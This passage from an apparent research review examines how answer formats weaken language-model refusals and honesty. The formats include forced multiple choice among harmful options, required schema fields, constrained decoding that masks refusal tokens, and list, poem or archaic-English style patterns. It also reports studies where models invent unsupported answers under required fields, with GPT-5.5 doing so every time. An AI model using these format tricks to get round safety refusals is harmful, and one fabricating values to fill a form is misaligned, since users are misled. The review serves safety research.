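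Listing the options also had a much larger effect with these sets, raising the rate on GPT-5's questions from 17% to 90% with no instruction to choose. Pressure from a forced choice does not easily explain that increase. The models may have taken the items for ordinary exam or business questions, and a response counts as a success if it calls one option more effective than the others. The researchers did not apply the strict measure to these sets, so it is unknown how many answers contained concrete harmful detail. The results are good evidence that resistance on one set of questions may not carry over to another, but weaker evidence about how dangerous the format is.

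### What the ablations show

Chen and colleagues ran an ablation on GPT-4o, removing one part of the prompt at a time to see how much it mattered. They used the Chinese questions and the format that asks for a choice and an explanation. The success rate fell from 31.0% to 8.7% without the options, but only to 30.0% without the request for an explanation. They concluded that the harmful options contribute more to the success rate than the pressure to explain.

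The rates for the question alone and for the options without comment complete a comparison of four conditions.

| GPT-4o, Chinese questions | No options | Four harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Instruction to answer and explain | 8.7% | 31.0% |

On their own, the options added 0.3 points and the instruction added 7.7. If these effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 9.0%. The actual rate was 22 points higher, so most of the increase came from combining them. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction also asks the model to choose when options are present. Still, it shows that asking for a detailed explanation can raise disclosure in ordinary prose too.

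The test without an explanation is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was told to give only the option, but the study's definition of success excludes a bare letter, so a model that obeyed should have scored close to zero. GPT-4o scored higher, so either it wrote more than a letter or the judge counted bare choices as successes. There is some evidence that the judge counted them. The human annotators who checked the judge counted any response that selected a harmful option, and they agreed with it 96% of the time. The judge's instructions also treat a preference among the options as a success. The result suggests that GPT-4o chose a harmful option about as often whether or not it had to explain. It can't show that the explanation adds no harm, because that would require scoring by the study's stricter definition.

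The strict measure has a related weakness, because the judge is instructed to accept a logical reason in favour of a harmful option as well as concrete procedures. Asking for reasons therefore tends to raise the strict rate. On the English questions, GPT-4o's strict rate was 6.3% when it had to pick an option and 32.0% when it also had to explain, while its ordinary rate rose only from 16.3% to 34.3%. The average strict rates above 50% include answers that justify a harmful choice without saying how to carry it out.

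Forbidding an explanation may have raised the success rate. GPT-4o scored 21.7% when the prompt told it to pick an option and did not mention explanations, and 30.0% when the prompt ruled them out, a difference of 25 questions out of 300. This fits Epifantsev and colleagues' finding that demanding only a letter suppresses refusal even when the options stay the same.

A further control kept the harmful question but replaced the four options with harmless ones. The models still usually chose an option, but the strict rate fell from 26.7–71.0% to 0.0–2.0% across four models and both languages. The judge was therefore not marking every answer to a harmful question as harmful. The result also shows that asking these models to choose and explain rarely led them to add harmful content of their own.

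However, the control can't show that harmful options weaken refusal, because the experiment changes both the content the model can endorse and whether a safe answer is available. A model that picks a harmless option discloses little and can satisfy both the format and its safety training, so harmless options work much like an option to decline.

With the same four models, format and harmful options, the control's strict rates are 3 to 12 points lower than the main experiment's, which gives an idea of how much these measurements vary. The drop from 31.0% to 8.7% is much larger, but differences of a few points between formats may only reflect this variation.

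A final test shuffled the options. When GPT-4o gave a harmful answer both before and after the shuffle, it chose the same option in 66.7% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. So its choice depended mostly on the content of the options and partly on their order.

The asker has already supplied four harmful ideas, and a choice among them carries at most two bits of information. That may matter if one option would work and the others would fail, but the reasons given for the choice can add much more. Chen and colleagues did not measure how much of the harmful content in each answer was absent from the request. Measuring this would distinguish agreement with a harmful idea from disclosure of new information.

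### Questions with no acceptable answer

Models also choose from bad options when the question is harmless. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, gave models questions with two wrong answers and told them to reply only with A or B. Some prompts warned that the right answer might be missing, some gave no hint, and some said the model must choose. A model passed if it pointed out that both options were wrong or gave the correct answer.

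Without a hint, GPT-4o never rejected both options when two wrong answers were offered to a simple addition question, though it scored 100% when one of the two was right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected both wrong answers 99% of the time with the hint and almost never without it. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku even chose an option when both were random nouns such as "chair". In a quiz, 14 of 50 human volunteers also failed to spot any of the three trick questions, even though they could type any answer they liked.

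The instruction to reply with a letter seems to cause many of the failures. In a follow-up test, removing it raised the pass rate from 9% to 84% without a hint, and from 0% to 95% when the prompt still said that the model must choose. Asking the models to reason step by step also helped greatly.

Training had mixed effects on this ability, and preference training can evidently either damage or restore it. The mathematical model Qwen2-Math-7B passed 99% of the time before training to follow instructions and please users, and 16% afterwards. DeepSeekMath-7B fell from 92% to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after further training on human feedback.

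A smaller test is more relevant to safety. It used 50 everyday questions, such as how to dispose of motor oil, and every answer option was unsafe or plainly wrong.

| | Warned | No hint | Must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 88% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 94% | 80% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 96% | 82% |

Each figure is the share of questions on which the model rejected both options. The last two columns differ only in a sentence telling the model to choose, so comparing them isolates the effect of that instruction well. GPT-4o's rejections fell from 44 to 34. The least favourable split of changes consistent with those totals gives a McNemar statistic of about 4.5, just above the usual threshold of 3.84, so the drop is probably real.

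Whether a model objects also seems to depend on how dangerous the options are. Without a hint, GPT-4o never objected to wrong sums, but it rejected 88% of the unsafe pairs. The two sets differ in other ways, but the format clearly doesn't stop a model from detecting the content of the options.

Chen and colleagues studied the opposite situation, in which someone asking a question such as how to store bleach wants safe advice, and an unsafe option is a wrong answer. In the harmful set, the options plausibly answer the request, so checking only whether an option fits the question wouldn't lead a model to object. Góral and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that a demand to choose suppresses objections, but they don't show how readily a model would help someone do harm.

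Both kinds of failure would make sense if models judge options against each other, since one option will always seem best even when all of them are bad. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposes that models do this, based on the finding that they answer consistently even when the correct option is missing.

Including a safe option in a multiple-choice question doesn't always lead a model to choose it. *Fake Alignment* (Wang, Teng and colleagues, 2023) tested 14 models on safety questions in open form and as multiple choice with a safe option. GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe on 100% of the open questions and chose the safe option on 96% of the multiple-choice questions. The figures were 100% and 45% for Baichuan2-13B, and 95% and 11% for MOSS. The lowest scores exaggerate the problem, because a model passed a question only if it chose the safe option in every ordering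 of the options. A model that always picked the first option would fail every question.

Wang and colleagues blame training that covers safe answers in prose but not in other formats. To test this, they trained two of the models on the safe answers to the open questions. Both then scored 100% on those questions, but on multiple-choice questions one model's score rose by only 12 points and the other's fell by 4. This supports the suspicion that a model may behave less safely in a format simply because its safety training rarely used that format.

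### Forced and unforced answers on harmless tasks

Requiring an answer can also change how often models refuse harmless tasks. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models how a person of a given race, religion, gender or disability would label a text. One task was to say whether the text was offensive. One version of the prompt put no restriction on the reply, a second told the model to give only the label, and a third added that the model must pick one.

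The researchers report that models refused more often when the reply was unrestricted. On the offensiveness task, Llama 3 8B refused 55% of unrestricted prompts and about 8% of restricted ones, while Gemma 2 9B refused 40% and nearly zero. But the Llama 2 models refused restricted prompts more often. The 7B version refused 61% of unrestricted prompts and about 84% of restricted ones, and the 13B version refused 74% and 94%. The rates for restricted prompts are inferred from each model's overall average.

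Telling a model that it must pick an option had almost no effect on refusal beyond that of the label-only instruction. The researchers' statistical model estimates that the label-only instruction cut the odds of refusal (the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing) by 77% and 78% for two of the question wordings and by 26% for the third. Adding the demand to pick one then changed these odds by no more than about 6% for any wording.

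The variation between wordings may reflect a flaw in the scoring. A program counted a response as a refusal if it began with certain phrases, including "no" followed by a comma or full stop. The two wordings with the large effects can be read as yes-or-no questions, so "No, this person would not call it offensive" would count as a refusal. Restricting the reply to a label would remove such answers. Some of the apparent format effect may therefore come from ordinary answers that the program misclassified as refusals.

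More pressure to choose can also bring refusals back, as the demand for a procedure did. Using the political questionnaire that inspired these three strengths, Röttger and colleagues found that Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions to choose but stopped when the prompt claimed that someone would suffer if they didn't choose. The causes probably differ, since the added words here sound manipulative and don't ask for more harmful content.

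### How the two hypotheses fare

The hypothesis that models refuse less often when they have no way to decline has good but qualified support. The most direct test is one of Chen and colleagues' remedies, which added an option to refuse to the four harmful ones. This brought the success rate below 7% for five of the six models tested, but Llama-3.1-8B barely improved. The added option may work partly by reminding models that refusal is acceptable, since a general instruction to put safety first lowered GPT-4o's rate by the same amount.

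For the multiple-choice format to work, something must push the model to stay within the options. When the researchers simply listed the options, none of which allowed the model to decline, the average success rate on the human-written questions was only 9% in Chinese and 13% in English. Most models refused in their own words. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did so under every format on those questions, so the prediction barely holds for them.

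The evidence is more mixed for the hypothesis that models endorse harmful content supplied to them more readily than they volunteer it. GPT-4o's drop to 8.7% without the options fits this hypothesis, as does the return of refusals when models have to write a procedure. But removing the options also lets the model answer in open prose, where it can easily decline, so that comparison can't separate the two hypotheses. When a refusal option was added, most of the models chose it even though the harmful content was still there to endorse, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis.

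The evidence still allows a weaker claim, that content supplied in the request makes a harmful answer easier once a model has to choose. Results from the model-written questions suggest that content alone can sometimes be enough, but they are inconclusive without the strict measure. A better experiment would present the same harmful ideas as prose and as options, each with and without an explicit way to decline, and count only the harmful detail that the request did not already contain.

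## Required fields and demands for a complete answer

Models that resisted the harmful multiple-choice questions mostly ignored the options and refused in their own words. A form with required fields may prevent this kind of refusal, depending on how the developer enforces the format.

### Asking for a schema and enforcing one

A developer who wants a data record can put the schema in the prompt and ask the model to follow it. The model usually complies, but it can still write a paragraph instead, which causes an error in the program expecting a record. Constrained decoding prevents this by working out, before each step, which tokens (words or pieces of words) could come next in a valid record and blocking all others. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) stresses that this guarantee covers only what the software can output, not what the model prefers.

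A model may refuse instead of filling in a schema that appears only in the prompt. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026), a language model had to classify 200 prompts by filling in a fixed schema, and it returned a valid record for 192. The other eight responses were refusals or messages urging the reader to seek help, and all eight came from the 22 prompts that the dataset marked as both harmful and about self-harm. The model only had to label these prompts, so refusing was arguably a mistake. Fully enforcing the schema would have made those eight messages impossible, but the study can't show what the model would have returned instead.

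*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026) notes that providers' structured-output features differ by company and version in how strictly they enforce a schema. Knowing that an experiment used such a feature therefore doesn't tell us whether the model could still have refused.

### How masking removes a refusal

At each step, a model gives every token *v* a probability *p*(*v*). Constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to one, a rule that *AdapTrack* (2025) writes out in full:

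*p*′(*v*) = *p*(*v*) / Σ *p*(*u*) if *v* is allowed, and *p*′(*v*) = 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all allowed tokens *u*.

Suppose someone asks a model to rate a film it knows nothing about, and the probability that its reply begins with "Sorry" is 0.90, with an opening brace (the character that starts a JSON record) 0.04, and with anything else 0.06. If the schema allows only the brace, the brace's probability becomes 0.04 / 0.04 = 1 and the probability of "Sorry" drops to zero, even if "Sorry" had started at 0.9999.

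The sum in the formula indicates how far the software has pushed the model from what it would have written. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) shows that this distortion is large when the sum is small and accumulates over the steps. In the film example, the distortion at the first step is −log₂ 0.04, or about 4.6 bits, and the model must continue from an opening it would rarely have chosen. If the brace had started with a probability of 0.90, the distortion would have been 0.15 bits.

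Masking can also cut off a qualification. Suppose a field accepts only "mixed" or "unknown", and the model begins its answer with "mixed" 60% of the time and "unknown" 40% of the time. Nine times out of ten, it would follow "mixed" with "but I have seen no reviews", which the schema forbids. Without enforcement, the model would write a bare "mixed" 6% of the time and "unknown" 40% of the time, so most of its valid answers would be "unknown". With enforcement, it writes a bare "mixed" 60% of the time, because the software blocks the qualification only after the model has written "mixed". *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that, in general, masking one token at a time is not equivalent to keeping only the valid answers a model would have given without masking.

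Security research has found that enforcing an output format can suppress refusals of harmful requests. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) warns that misuse could produce valid but malicious tool calls.

### PhantomFill

The fullest test of required fields uses questions that models cannot answer. In *PhantomFill* (July 2026), Usman showed thirteen models social-media posts with engagement counts, such as 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The models had to describe how people were reacting. Any specific description was invented, because the posts contained no evidence of how people reacted.

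The post and the question stayed the same across three formats. The first asked for two to four sentences of prose. The second was a JSON schema in which every field accepted an escape value, an entry used when there is no answer. The escape value was "insufficient evidence" for fields with a fixed list of values and null for the others. The third was a schema with no escape values that required a sentiment label from a fixed list, a minimum number of themes and a representative reaction. A program scored the JSON answers, and a language model judged the prose. A second judge from another model family agreed with the first on 93% of the prose answers.

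| Share of answers that were invented | Prose | Schema with escape values | Schema with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 100% | 100% |
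| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 40 trials, except for Opus 4.8's two schema formats, which had 53 each.

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. In 40 trials per format, it invented an answer once in prose, never in JSON with escape values that let it decline, and every time in JSON with required fields. Both schemas asked for JSON and the same program scored both, so neither JSON alone nor a different scoring program can explain the change. If each post appeared once under each schema, all 40 outcomes changed in the same direction, which gives a McNemar statistic of 40, far above the usual significance threshold.

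Most of the other models were already dishonest in prose. Ten of the thirteen models invented answers in every trial with required fields, but many of them did so almost as often in prose. Across all thirteen, the average rate of invented answers rises from 75% in prose to 85% with required fields. Without GPT-5.5, it rises only from 81% to 84%. The experiment therefore shows that required fields can turn a reliably honest model into a reliably dishonest one, but GPT-5.5 is the only striking example.

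Haiku 4.5 moved in the opposite direction. It described a non-existent reaction in 55% of its prose answers, but when given required fields it refused all 40 times and explained in prose why it could not fill them honestly. Perhaps the demand for specific values made the missing evidence more obvious. Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials and invented an answer in about 7. Sonnet 4.6 invented answers at least 90% of the time in every format. Usman concludes that resistance comes from training, not size, since Sonnet did worse than both the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus. That is plausible, but three models from one company are thin evidence, and their training is not public.

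GPT-5.5 always used the escape values and Opus 4.8 nearly always did, but the nine open-weight models still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. Only Gemma 4 26B clearly did better with escape values than when answering in prose.

Models can also overuse an escape value. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions with an "Unknown" option and estimated that models had the answer in 32% to 41% of the cases where they chose "Unknown". A fair test of an escape value also needs answerable questions, to show how often models use it unnecessarily.

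Usman accessed GPT-5.5 and the Claude models through their makers' command-line coding tools, which may add hidden instructions. Usman argues that these instructions could only have weakened the effect, but they might equally have strengthened it by telling a model to follow formats strictly.

### The enforced runs and the ignored instruction

In the main experiment, the schemas appeared only in the prompt, so Haiku could refuse. Usman repeated the test on five open-weight models with constrained decoding, which forces the output to match the schema. The models invented answers in 98% to 100% of trials with required fields, and in every trial when the schema also permitted escape values. In the 203 trials that produced output, no model used an escape value in the three fields describing the reaction. Two models used escape values a total of 12 times in a fourth field, for how controversial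 the post was.

Usman thinks the models used the escape value only where they didn't have to give up an answer to do so. They may instead have found controversy harder to guess than sentiment. Either way, the same five models had already invented an average of 94% of their answers in prose, so enforcement had few refusals to suppress. The result shows that high rates of invention don't depend on a model's freedom to leave the schema, but it doesn't show how a model such as Haiku would respond to enforcement, which would have made all 40 of its refusals impossible.

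Enforcing a format does not always make a model less careful. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ordering agents that were only prompted to use a JSON format with agents that had to follow a schema. With the schema, the rate of unsafe acceptances fell from 13.3% to 8.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.0% to 41.7% for Gemma-2-2B. It barely changed for two larger models. The risk in this study was a bad transaction, so it provides little evidence about the disclosure of dangerous information, but it is a reason not to blame enforcement for every failure in a structured format.

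Usman also tested whether telling models not to infer sentiment, and to state when there was no reaction data, would stop them from inventing answers. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models, including GPT-5.5, which still invented an answer every time. Phi-4's rate of invented answers fell from 100% to 0% because it returned a record full of nulls, which strict schema enforcement could have blocked. Opus 4.8 resisted inventing answers with or without the instruction.

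In prose, the same instruction had cut inventions from 39% to 4%. Usman concludes that a format can cancel a safeguard written into the prompt. But the prose figures come from an earlier version of the task, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. The schema test also had only ten trials per model, and ten inventions in ten trials are compatible with a true rate as low as about 72%, so the instruction may have had a modest effect that the test missed.

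### Closed values and free text

In a second set of questions, Usman gave four models 20 customer-support tickets with details such as priority and the number of earlier contacts, but no transcript of the customer's call. GPT-5.5 again invented information in every record with required fields, but none when it answered in prose or could use escape values.

| Required field | Type of answer | Records with an invention |
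|---|---|---|
| Customer's sentiment | One value from a fixed list | 20 of 20 |
| Main complaints | A list of text entries | 3 of 20 |
| Representative quote | Free text | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5.5 might choose "frustrated" for sentiment because the ticket had high priority and three earlier contacts. In the quote field, it wrote that none was available. A model can decline inside a free-text field, but it can do so in a fixed list only if one of the values allows it.

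A record counted as fabricated if it contained even one invented value, so the 100% rate for tickets comes from the sentiment field alone. A forced guess about someone's mood is also less serious than a made-up quotation. Usman groups minimum-length lists with closed fields, arguing that neither can hold a disclaimer. The list behaved more like free text in the tickets, but GPT-5.5 did invent themes for the social-media posts, so lists could behave like either type of field.

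The instructions in *SO-Bench* (2025), a test of extracting data from images, also treat text fields and closed fields differently. When a required value is missing from an image, the model must fill a text field with hash marks but give a closed field the first value on its list, unless the schema supplies a default. A reader will notice the hash marks but can't tell a placeholder chosen from the list from a real finding. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) describes an extraction system that tries to catch such errors by using two prompts. One asks for every field, which tends to produce plausible values even for absent ones, and the other asks only for what stands out in the document. The system treats a value as suspect if it appears only in the answer to the first prompt.

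The three Claude models never invented customer details in any format. When the fields were required, Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose all 20 times. Opus returned valid JSON in its own layout, with a status indicating insufficient data and a reason. Usman calls this a structured refusal. It still breaks the requested schema, but another program can read it, and some providers reserve a separate field for refusals. When the tickets included a transcript, all four models filled in every field correctly, so the models that refused were not generally reluctant to use the form.

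Models also have to recognise missing information when they use tools. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) tested seven models on tasks where the user had left out a value that a tool required. The models chose correctly between acting and holding back 70% to 82% of the time. They could always hold back in these tasks, so a format that demanded an answer can't explain their errors.

### From missing knowledge to harm

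PhantomFill measures whether models decline when they don't know something. In a safety refusal, the model may know the answer but have good reason to withhold it. An invented public reaction misleads the user, but it doesn't disclose anything dangerous. GPT-5.5's 100% result is therefore not an estimate of how often required fields would make it answer harmful questions.

Masking blocks the word "Sorry" whether the model would refuse because it lacks the information or because the information is dangerous. A model that lacks the information can then only guess, while one that has dangerous information might disclose it, give a false answer or fill the field with something harmless.

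The two kinds of refusal involve similar changes inside some models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four matched questions. Each set had one question about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one that a model should refuse on grounds such as safety or privacy, and a harmless, answerable version of each. In six small models, the two kinds of refusal shifted internal activity in similar directions, with a similarity between 0.70 and 0.79, where 1 means identical.

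A simple classifier trained on this activity to recognise safety refusals also recognised refusals for lack of knowledge, with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on refusals for lack of knowledge was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that different internal directions produced different dominant types of refusal. Neither study varied the output format, but both suggest caution in applying PhantomFill's results to harmful requests.

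Real requests can also fall under both headings. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) argues that no list of reasons for refusal can fully separate them, because someone can always write a request that a model is both unable and unwilling to fulfil. Sonnet 4.6's results may be an example. The model invented the views of a crowd in 90% of trials but never the words of a customer. Usman suggests that safety training may teach models to treat inventing a person's words as harmful. But the ticket schema also asked for a direct quotation, which made the invention more obvious, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

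Two experiments provide some related evidence about harmful requests, though neither compared a required field with an optional one. Epifantsev and colleagues found that demanding a single letter, which is also a closed value, suppressed refusals. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that writing tool descriptions as schemas weakened an internal refusal signal in a model.

To test whether PhantomFill's findings extend to harmful requests, researchers would have to repeat its comparison with requests that models refuse in prose. The wording and fields would stay the same, and only whether an escape value was available would change. Running both versions with and without format enforcement would separate the pressure to fill the form from the model's inability to output a refusal. Scoring would need to check whether each value was correct and whether it added anything harmful to what the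 user already knew.

The hypothesis that demanding a complete answer lowers refusal or produces false content has support so far only where the model lacks knowledge, and even there the result depends on the model. GPT-5.5 fits the hypothesis perfectly. Haiku contradicts it, and its refusals resemble the behaviour of people who quit a survey that won't let them skip a question. Survey research also suggested that forced answers would often be false, though its evidence was weak. PhantomFill can't test that prediction for models that know the answer, because its questions have no true answers. It is still unknown whether a required field would lead such a model to give accurate dangerous information or a plausible falsehood.

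### Longer answers and more items

Hardly any published research varies only the length, number of items or completeness that a harmful request demands. The closest experiment on length used diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text of a preset size instead of writing from left to right, so researchers can change the size without rewording the request. *A2D* (2025) did this with adversarial harmful requests and found that, in an ordinary instruction-trained model, the attack success rate fell steadily as the block got shorter. The pattern did not hold in every version that had further training. A shorter block has less room for harmful detail, so the result doesn't show that the model became more willing to refuse.

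Other studies examine lengths other than the requested one. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) varied the amount of harmful text the user supplied, which had little effect on most models. *HarmBench* (2024), a set of tests for attacks on models, found that the number of tokens researchers let a model generate could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. This limit is a test setting, not part of the request, but it could easily distort an experiment on requested length. If the software cuts every answer off at the same point, a request for ten items may appear to produce no more than a request for three.

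*Phare* (2025) found that most models gave more misinformation when told to be concise, likely because correcting a false assumption takes space. The researchers checked 50 judgements with the instruction and 50 without, and found three errors in each group, so a judge's preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the result. Asking for a short answer could also make it harder for a model to refuse with an explanation, but *Phare* tested factual accuracy, not responses to harmful requests.

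Asking for more can also make refusal more likely. Jordan asked nine models either to name one institution that deserved a particular criticism or to rank every institution of its kind. The models complied with the single pick in 4% to 59% of trials, depending on the model, and declined the full ranking in 82% to 100%. But when asking for the ranking, Jordan also told the models to call their list objectively correct and to insult anyone who disagreed, so the effect of the number of items can't be separated from the effect of those two demands.

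The kind of content requested may matter more than the amount. Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, none of them openly harmful, and asked instead for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 cases, the model then answered every time. Chen and colleagues similarly saw refusals return when they demanded a procedure. A longer or more complete answer to a harmful request is often more usable, so an experiment that increases length without controlling the content could find more refusals for that reason alone.

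Extra fields can draw out extra material in harmless tasks, but the material may be worthless. *SilentProbe* (2026) gave models a tool with twenty fields for a task that needed three, and they filled an average of 5.4. Some filled in a code that marks a position in a list of search results, which they had no way of knowing. Two models did this in every call (58 and 67 calls, respectively), while five others never did in 72 calls. When the tool had only the three relevant fields, the average fell to exactly 3.0.

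The hypothesis that more slots draw out more harmful items is therefore untested. *SilentProbe* supports the idea that models fill the slots they are given, but its invented codes are worthless content, which would count against the hypothesis in a test of harm. A direct test would ask for one, three or ten items on the same harmful subject, at the same level of detail and with enough room for a full answer. It would count refusals separately from items that are distinct, correct and harmful.

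## Lists, verse, data formats and tool calls

A model asked for a list or a poem can still refuse in its own words, which an enforced schema prevents. If asking for a list or a poem still lowers the refusal rate, the cause can't be that the model had no way to decline.

### Harmful requests with and without a style pattern

Xiao and colleagues ran the broadest test of ordinary style patterns. They took harmful requests from seven public test sets and had GPT-4o reduce each one to its core, using only words from the original. Whatever GPT-4o removed counted as the style pattern. They discarded the 4% of requests that came back unchanged, leaving 2,134 pairs, and used a second model and a manual check of 100 examples to confirm that the core phrases were sound. They then sent both versions of each request to 36 models from seven families, and GPT-4o judged the responses.

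The attack success rate was higher with the style pattern for 32 of the 36 models. If the patterns made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in 10,000 trials. The Mistral models showed the largest rises, followed by DeepSeek, OLMo, Qwen and the one GPT model, GPT-4o mini. The Llama and Gemma models rose less, and some gave fewer harmful answers with the pattern than without it. Trends were much the same with two other judges. Neither a model's size nor its release date predicted how much it was affected. However, the newest of the 36 came out in early 2025, so the results may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

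The researchers looked for an explanation in the models' attention weights, which determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. For every model except GPT-4o mini, they subtracted the average attention to the harmful core from the average attention to the words of the style pattern. Models with a higher result tended to show larger rises, with a rank correlation of 0.456 (1 would be a perfect match between the two rankings). This moderate relationship is probably less firm than it looks, because the 35 models come from only six families, and models in a family share much of their training, so they are not independent cases. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain what a model does.

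The correlation disappeared in two of the seven test sets. One contains blunt requests that the models almost always refused, with an average success rate of 3%, so there was little variation to explain. In the other, which covers medical ethics, the models barely differed in how they divided their attention.

Xiao and colleagues also checked whether the risky patterns were common in training data. They could do this only for the OLMo models, whose instruction-tuning data (the example requests and answers used in fine-tuning) are public. A pattern's two-word sequences appeared more often in those data when adding the pattern led to a harmful answer than when it did not. Longer patterns were also slightly riskier, but length accounts for less than 2% of the variation between requests (correlation 0.129).

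### What else disappears with the pattern

Removing a style pattern often removes the request too, leaving just a noun phrase such as "healthy snacks". A model given only a harmful noun phrase might respond with a definition, a clarifying question or a warning. None of these would count as a harmful answer, even if the model would have complied with a full request in either list or prose form.

In the examples that Xiao and colleagues print, six of the seven core phrases are commands, and most command something that a text model can't do. A question about how to kill a person becomes an order to kill one. A request to explain how to write a deceptive email becomes an order to write it, which is a different task. GPT-4o also cut content, such as a demand for detailed instructions and the patients' diagnosis in a medical request. All of these changes alter the content of the request rather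 than its style, and they could raise or lower the success rate.

Other experiments confirm that the requested action has a large effect of its own. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, split 147 harmful requests into a topic, a requested action and a phrase setting the level of detail, such as "step by step". They replaced or removed each part separately and recorded how often seven models called a tool to fetch a web page. Neutralising the action changed the rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the level of detail. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) rewrote requests for help with research fraud in four ways and tested them on eight models. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of asking the model to do it, affected refusal most.

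Xiao and colleagues partly address this weakness with a smaller controlled test. They prepared 50 harmful core phrases by hand, added each of six fixed style patterns to every phrase, and tested the same 36 models.

| Requested style | Average change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| List | +1.5 points |
| Code function | +3.5 points |
| Legal document | +5.1 points |
| Poem | +10.2 points |
| News story | +13.4 points |
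| Shakespearean English | +28.7 points |

The baseline is still the core phrase alone, so each pattern again adds a request as well as a style. Because all six patterns add a request, its absence from the baseline can't explain why they differ so much from each other. The list pattern supplies a verb too, but it added only about 27 harmful answers across 1,800 pairs of responses. This suggests that neither the verb nor the list mattered much here, unless asking for a list makes models more cautious and so hides the effect of the verb.

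The control therefore supports the general claim that style affects refusal, but weakens it for lists, the paper's leading example. The effect also varied between models. Shakespearean English raised the success rate for 31 of them, and the legal document raised it for 16, fewer than half.

Some of these styles change the content of an answer as well as its form. A news story reports events, often invented ones, and a poem can treat a harmful subject without explaining how to do anything. Xiao and colleagues' success rate doesn't measure how much usable detail the answers contained, so the 13-point rise for news stories could be mostly unpleasant fiction. Shakespearean English is a better test in this respect because it changes the wording of an answer but not its subject or purpose.

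### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Xiao and colleagues use the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain why a request for old-fashioned English would make a model less careful. They trace the hypothesis to work by Zhou and colleagues in 2023 and by others since. According to this hypothesis, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant mostly teaches it the surface style of good answers. A model might learn what helpful lists and refusals look like without learning a general principle about which requests are dangerous.

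Fine-tuning data contain many harmless requests for lists, and the example answers always comply, so a model could learn to associate requests for lists with compliance. When a harmful request asks for a list, that association could sometimes outweigh what the model has learned about the subject, making the model more likely to comply.

Researchers can test the hypothesis directly by training a model on harmless examples in one style and checking whether it becomes more likely to answer harmful requests in that style.

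### Training on harmless lists and poems

Xiao and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,000 harmless instructions from a public dataset, none of which originally involved lists or poems, and rewrote each one as a request for a list, as a request for a poem, and with no style pattern. A fourth version kept the varied styles of the original instructions. The list and poem requests came in two forms, with the pattern at the start or at the end. GPT-4o answered every version, and the researchers removed any answer that touched on safety. They trained a separate copy of the model on each set and tested each copy on the 2,134 harmful requests, rewritten in the same styles.

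Every kind of training raised the attack success rate, including training without any style pattern. Earlier work had found that harmless fine-tuning can erode refusal. More importantly, the rate rose further when the training and test styles matched. A model trained on lists became much more likely to answer harmful requests for lists, and a model trained on poems became more likely to answer harmful requests for poems. This additional rise was already clear less than halfway through the first pass over the data. It shrank when the researchers mixed in examples without a style pattern, and was about the same whether the pattern came at the start or the end.

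This comparison is much better controlled than the one between requests with and without a pattern. Each trained model faced the same harmful subjects, so the matching effect can't come from a missing verb or an easier set of questions. Training on lists had a broader effect than training on poems, because it also raised the success rate in other styles. Training on varied styles did the least damage.

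A model trained on lists learned mostly to respond to being asked for a list, rather than to particular words such as "create a list". When the researchers tested it with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words, the success rate still rose substantially. It rose much less when the training and test requests shared an opening word but not a style.

In a larger experiment, researchers trained three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each of six styles and tested each model in the style it had learned. The table shows the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, when the researchers took no precautions.

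| Training and test style | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | +26.9 | +7.5 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +29.1 | +28.2 |
| News story | +34.2 | +39.7 | +1.6 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +70.5 | +43.7 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.0 | +16.0 |
| Code function | +36.0 | +11.4 | +2.9 |

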